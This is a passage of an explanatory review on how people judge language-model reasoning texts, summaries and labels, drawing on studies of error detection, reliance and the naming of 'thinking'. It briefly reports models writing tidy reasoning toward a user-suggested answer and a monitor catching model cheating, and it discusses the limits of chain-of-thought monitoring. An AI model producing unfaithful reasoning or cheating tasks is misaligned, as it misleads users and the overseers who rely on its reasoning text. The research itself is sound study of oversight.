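The researchers also varied the tone, using words such as "definitely" in one version and "might" in another. Participants reported errors in 40.5% of cases with confident wording, 47.0% with neutral wording and 50.4% with hedged wording. Their stated trust barely changed. These averages appear to include cases where the reasoning was sound and any reported error was a false alarm, so confident wording may have made people less suspicious in general rather than worse at telling good reasoning from bad. A summarizer that turns "probably 225" into "225" could have a similar effect.

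Layout also affects how well people find mistakes, and they don't necessarily prefer the layout that helps them most. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, gave 50 people short solutions by GPT-5, some with a planted mistake, in six formats. With plain step-by-step text, participants located the mistake 95.5% of the time and wrongly flagged 7.7% of the correct solutions.

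With the most popular format overall, which set out a plan before carrying it out, participants located only 57.1% of the mistakes and wrongly flagged 19.2% of the correct solutions. Each person judged each format only once in this part of the study, so the percentages are based on a few dozen judgements at most. The solutions also averaged about four steps, whereas real reasoning can run to thousands of tokens.

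### Can readers tell which sentences mattered?

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can follow how one part of a model's reasoning leads to another. They used reasoning by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 on school arithmetic problems. To find out what a sentence depended on, they deleted earlier sentences one at a time and had the model write the later sentence again.

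Eighty people with university degrees then saw the original reasoning with one sentence marked. They had to choose which of four earlier sentences, if removed, would change the marked one. As a hint, they saw how the changed sentence would begin.

In one example, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the marked sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct choice was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." The earlier sentence that repeats the figures from the problem is a natural choice, but deleting it did not change what the model wrote, as the model could still read the figures in the problem.

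Participants chose correctly 29% of the time on average, compared with 25% for guessing. The best score was 48%. People who spent longer on a question did no better, and neither did those with a scientific background. On half of the questions, at least half of the participants chose the same sentence, but this shared answer was right only 40% of the time.

The average combines two very different scores, 37.8% on R1's reasoning and 20.9% on Qwen-3's. The Qwen-3 score is below chance, which suggests that participants were drawn to plausible but wrong sentences.

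The test also doesn't establish which steps led to the answer, since deleting "let me break this down" might change the next sentence without changing the final result. Someone who chose the sentence with the 60 metres misjudged what the model would write next, but may still have understood the arithmetic. The result is a good reason to doubt readers' accounts of how a model worked, but a weaker reason to doubt their ability to check a calculation.

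Other studies also found that readers struggle to identify the important parts. Participants in the experiment by Lim and colleagues agreed little about which step led most directly to the answer. Their agreement ranged from 0.11 to 0.37 across the formats, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement.

In a small preliminary study for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), participants found long reasoning repetitive and poorly structured. Self-corrections in the reasoning made it hard for them to connect the premises with the conclusion. Some checked the reasoning against web searches or their own knowledge, which may be more reliable than rereading it.

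### Full reasoning, a summary or nothing

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a choice, because people can trust a model without acting on its advice or act on advice they don't fully trust. More reliance is useful when the model is right and harmful when it is wrong, so a good display should help people accept right answers and reject wrong ones.

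Chen and colleagues tested this with 752 people who played hiring managers. Participants decided whether to hire each candidate, saw Gemini's recommendation and then made a final decision. They earned money for correct decisions. In the first 20 rounds, participants and Gemini had the same two ratings of each candidate, for education and experience. In the next 20, participants also had a rating for personality fit, and the researchers told them that Gemini did not have it.

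When participants had the same information as Gemini, their final decisions agreed with it 88.7% of the time without visible reasoning and 90.7% with extensive reasoning. Following Gemini was sensible because the researchers had calibrated the task so that it would be more accurate than people at this stage.

With the extra rating, which Gemini didn't have, people could do better than the model, but visible reasoning still made them more likely to follow it. Agreement was 77.3% without reasoning, 81.3% with brief reasoning and 81.7% with extensive reasoning. Visible reasoning also reduced the accuracy gain from the extra rating, from 18.2 percentage points without reasoning to 16.2 with brief reasoning and 15.0 with extensive reasoning.

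The loss was small but statistically significant. Shortening the reasoning did not clearly prevent it, though the brief version was not a true summary. It contained only the first of the extensive version's three arguments for the same recommendation.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, compared full reasoning with a real summary. Their participants were high school graduates, who judged R1's answers to difficult questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person saw eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for judging them correctly. There were five groups of 25 people:

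| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgements that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer, written afterwards | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

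Palod and colleagues conclude that seeing a model's reasoning makes people more likely to accept its answers, right or wrong. Their figures don't support this for wrong answers, which people accepted about as often with the full reasoning as without it. People did accept right answers more often when they saw the full reasoning. The summary led to a smaller increase, which may be due to chance.

The paper also recommends showing arguments on both sides, which produced the lowest acceptance of wrong answers. But each figure in that column is based on only about 100 judgements, so a gap of seven points could easily arise by chance, and the paper reports no significance tests.

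People accepted about half of the wrong answers whatever they saw, which is a stronger reason for concern. Finding the full reasoning helpful was also a poor guide to whether the answer was right. When people said it had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, they accepted 87% of the answers, but only 56% of their judgements were correct. When they said it hadn't helped, they accepted 36%, and 67% of their judgements were correct.

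People also found the argument written afterwards most informative about how the AI reached its answer. They said it helped them understand this in 83.0% of cases, compared with 56.5% for the full reasoning. But a different model, DeepSeek V3, had written that argument to defend an answer R1 had already given.

### The dispute over the word "thinking"

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that researchers should stop calling these texts "reasoning traces" or "thinking traces". The names imply that a model takes steps like those of a person solving a problem, and that users can see its thinking by reading the text. They call this naming dangerous because it gives people a false idea of how the models work and how to use them, and leads to questionable research.

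*Beyond Semantics* (2025), from the same research group, accepts that the text improves answers and that specialists may be able to study its effects inside the network, but denies that it has a dependable meaning for ordinary users. It also advises against relying on the text to monitor safety without better evidence that it corresponds to the model's internal computation.

Some earlier evidence supports this position. Models have learned to solve problems from false reasoning, and Claude has written tidy steps towards an answer the user had already suggested.

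Reasoning text can carry useful information without being a record of thought. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 237 reasoning texts and found 24 that contained an error but ended with the right answer. In 22 of these, the model corrected the error, made it in a side branch or a supplementary claim, or reached a conclusion that did not depend on it. The other two reached the right answer without a valid argument. The paper presents those two as examples, not as an estimate of how often this happens. Even a valid argument may differ from the computation that produced the answer.

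Other models can also use the information in visible thinking. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026), weaker models continued from the reasoning of stronger ones. Even when that reasoning had led to a wrong answer, the weaker models were more likely to reach the right one if it came from a model whose reasoning was generally easy to continue. This suggests that the reasoning contained more than an answer to copy, although the result may not apply to human readers.

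Reading a model's visible thinking helped OpenAI's monitor catch much more cheating, so the advice against monitoring goes too far if it means ignoring that text. A warning sign in the text can be useful even if it doesn't fully explain the model's behavior, as long as nobody treats the absence of one as proof that the model behaved well.

The objection to the name is stronger, because a company can provide the same information under a plainer label, such as "reasoning text" or "summary of working". It is unclear whether a different label would change how people use the information. Cox and colleagues varied the content of the thinking, and Chen and colleagues varied whether people saw it, but neither study compared the word "thinking" with another label.

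### What labels and warnings could do

A label should at least be accurate. Readers who see "Summary written by another model" learn something they wouldn't guess from the first-person voice, and those who see "some reasoning may be missing" are alerted to omissions, the kind of error they are least likely to notice. Such labels are worth using for honesty alone, but these studies don't show that they would improve anyone's decisions.

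Telling people about a model's weakness may not stop its visible reasoning from swaying them. In the hiring experiment, participants were still swayed even though they knew what information Gemini lacked. But they followed Gemini less than when it had the same information they did, so they may have partly allowed for the weakness.

Specific warnings may help more than general ones. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), some participants who saw the sources of a system's uncertainty said they used them to judge when to trust it less. A label could similarly list gaps the reader can check, such as tests the model didn't run or a release date it couldn't find. However, earlier research cited by *Signals, Evidence, and Context* found that links to evidence can increase trust even when the evidence gives weak support.

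Changing how summaries are worded is another possible intervention. The results on tone are a reason for summarizers to keep the doubts in the original reasoning and avoid adding words such as "clearly". But adding doubts that the model never expressed would make the summary less accurate.

Developers should test any label by its effect on decisions, since people may say they trust a system less but keep using it the same way. In that uncertainty study, stated trust was only moderately correlated with following the system's advice (r = 0.425). *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that helps people check a model's claims against the evidence in research papers. The interface lowered people's stated trust, but the study found no significant change in how much they relied on the model. A proper test of a warning would show people the same right and wrong answers with and without it, and count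 how many of each they accept.
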